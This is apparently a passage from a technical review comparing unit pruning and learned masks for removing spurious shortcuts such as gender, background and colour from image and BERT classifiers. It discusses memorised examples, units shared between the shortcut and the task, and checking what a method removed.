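A network may not use the attribute named as a possible shortcut. Nahon and colleagues trained a CelebA network to detect glasses, with gender as the possible shortcut. The full network was already 98.42% accurate, and an auxiliary head predicted gender from it no better than chance. FFW's mask changed accuracy by 0.16 points. A check like this before pruning would avoid removing flagged units for no benefit.

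When several shortcuts are known, pruning flagged units needs less group information than learning a group-weighted mask. Two classes and five yes-or-no shortcuts make 64 groups, many of which may have few images or none. The mask needs examples from these groups, while pruning needs only a probe set for each of the five shortcuts. BISE's masks performed poorly even with two shortcuts.

This advantage is still theoretical, since removing the units for five concepts might also remove much of what the task needs. Correcting only the named shortcuts is also risky, because a network that can no longer use one shortcut may depend more on another. De Moura Matos and colleagues raise this concern about debiasing in general, and FFW and BISE address it with a separate auxiliary head for each colour.

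### Shared units and memorised examples

Many units serve both the shortcut and the task. In Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT experiment, removing three heads that detected repeated words also destroyed the model's ability to detect when two nouns had changed places. A unit's score for the shortcut concept doesn't indicate whether the task also depends on that unit. A mask's training loss includes the task, so a search can keep a shared unit if removing it would lower accuracy too much. A mask over weights can also cut only some of the unit's connections.

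Flagged pruning could include a similar safeguard by also scoring each unit for the task and sparing flagged units that score highly. Yeo and colleagues' method does something like this when it separates spurious heads from useful ones. Yeo and colleagues also observed a representation of the association between class and background, which doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Masks are at a disadvantage when the training set has few counterexamples, because the network may already have memorised them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) ranked neurons by gradient or magnitude for each group in Waterbirds. Zeroing only the top one to three neurons changed a group's accuracy on the training images. The paper concludes that a small set of neurons is critical to memorising the groups.

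If some neurons have memorised rare training images, a mask search that gives extra weight to those images may keep those neurons, even if they are useless for new images. The random masks and sparsity penalty in DCWP can't remove what the network memorised before the search. Computing a flagging score on other images avoids this problem, unless the user retrains the last layer on the rare images or uses them to decide how many units to remove.

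### Checking what a method removed

Before removing a flagged unit, a person can look at the images that activate it most and judge whether they show water. Checking 100 flagged units this way might take an afternoon. A person can't do the same for a mask over single weights, because a single weight has no meaning they could recognise in a picture.

Masks over whole units are easier to check. Network dissection could label the filters that BISE removes on Biased MNIST. If most of them detected colour, this would support the idea that the mask removes the shortcut. If they didn't, the mask might work by changing how the remaining filters combine, which is plausible because BISE's finished subnetwork still carried most of the information about colour.

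Inspection also has limits. The annotation head in the chest X-ray model would pass any visual check, yet removing it had no measurable effect on the images with annotations. A convincing check would therefore need both the images that activate a unit and the change in each group's accuracy when that unit is removed. Measuring that change again requires some group-labeled images.
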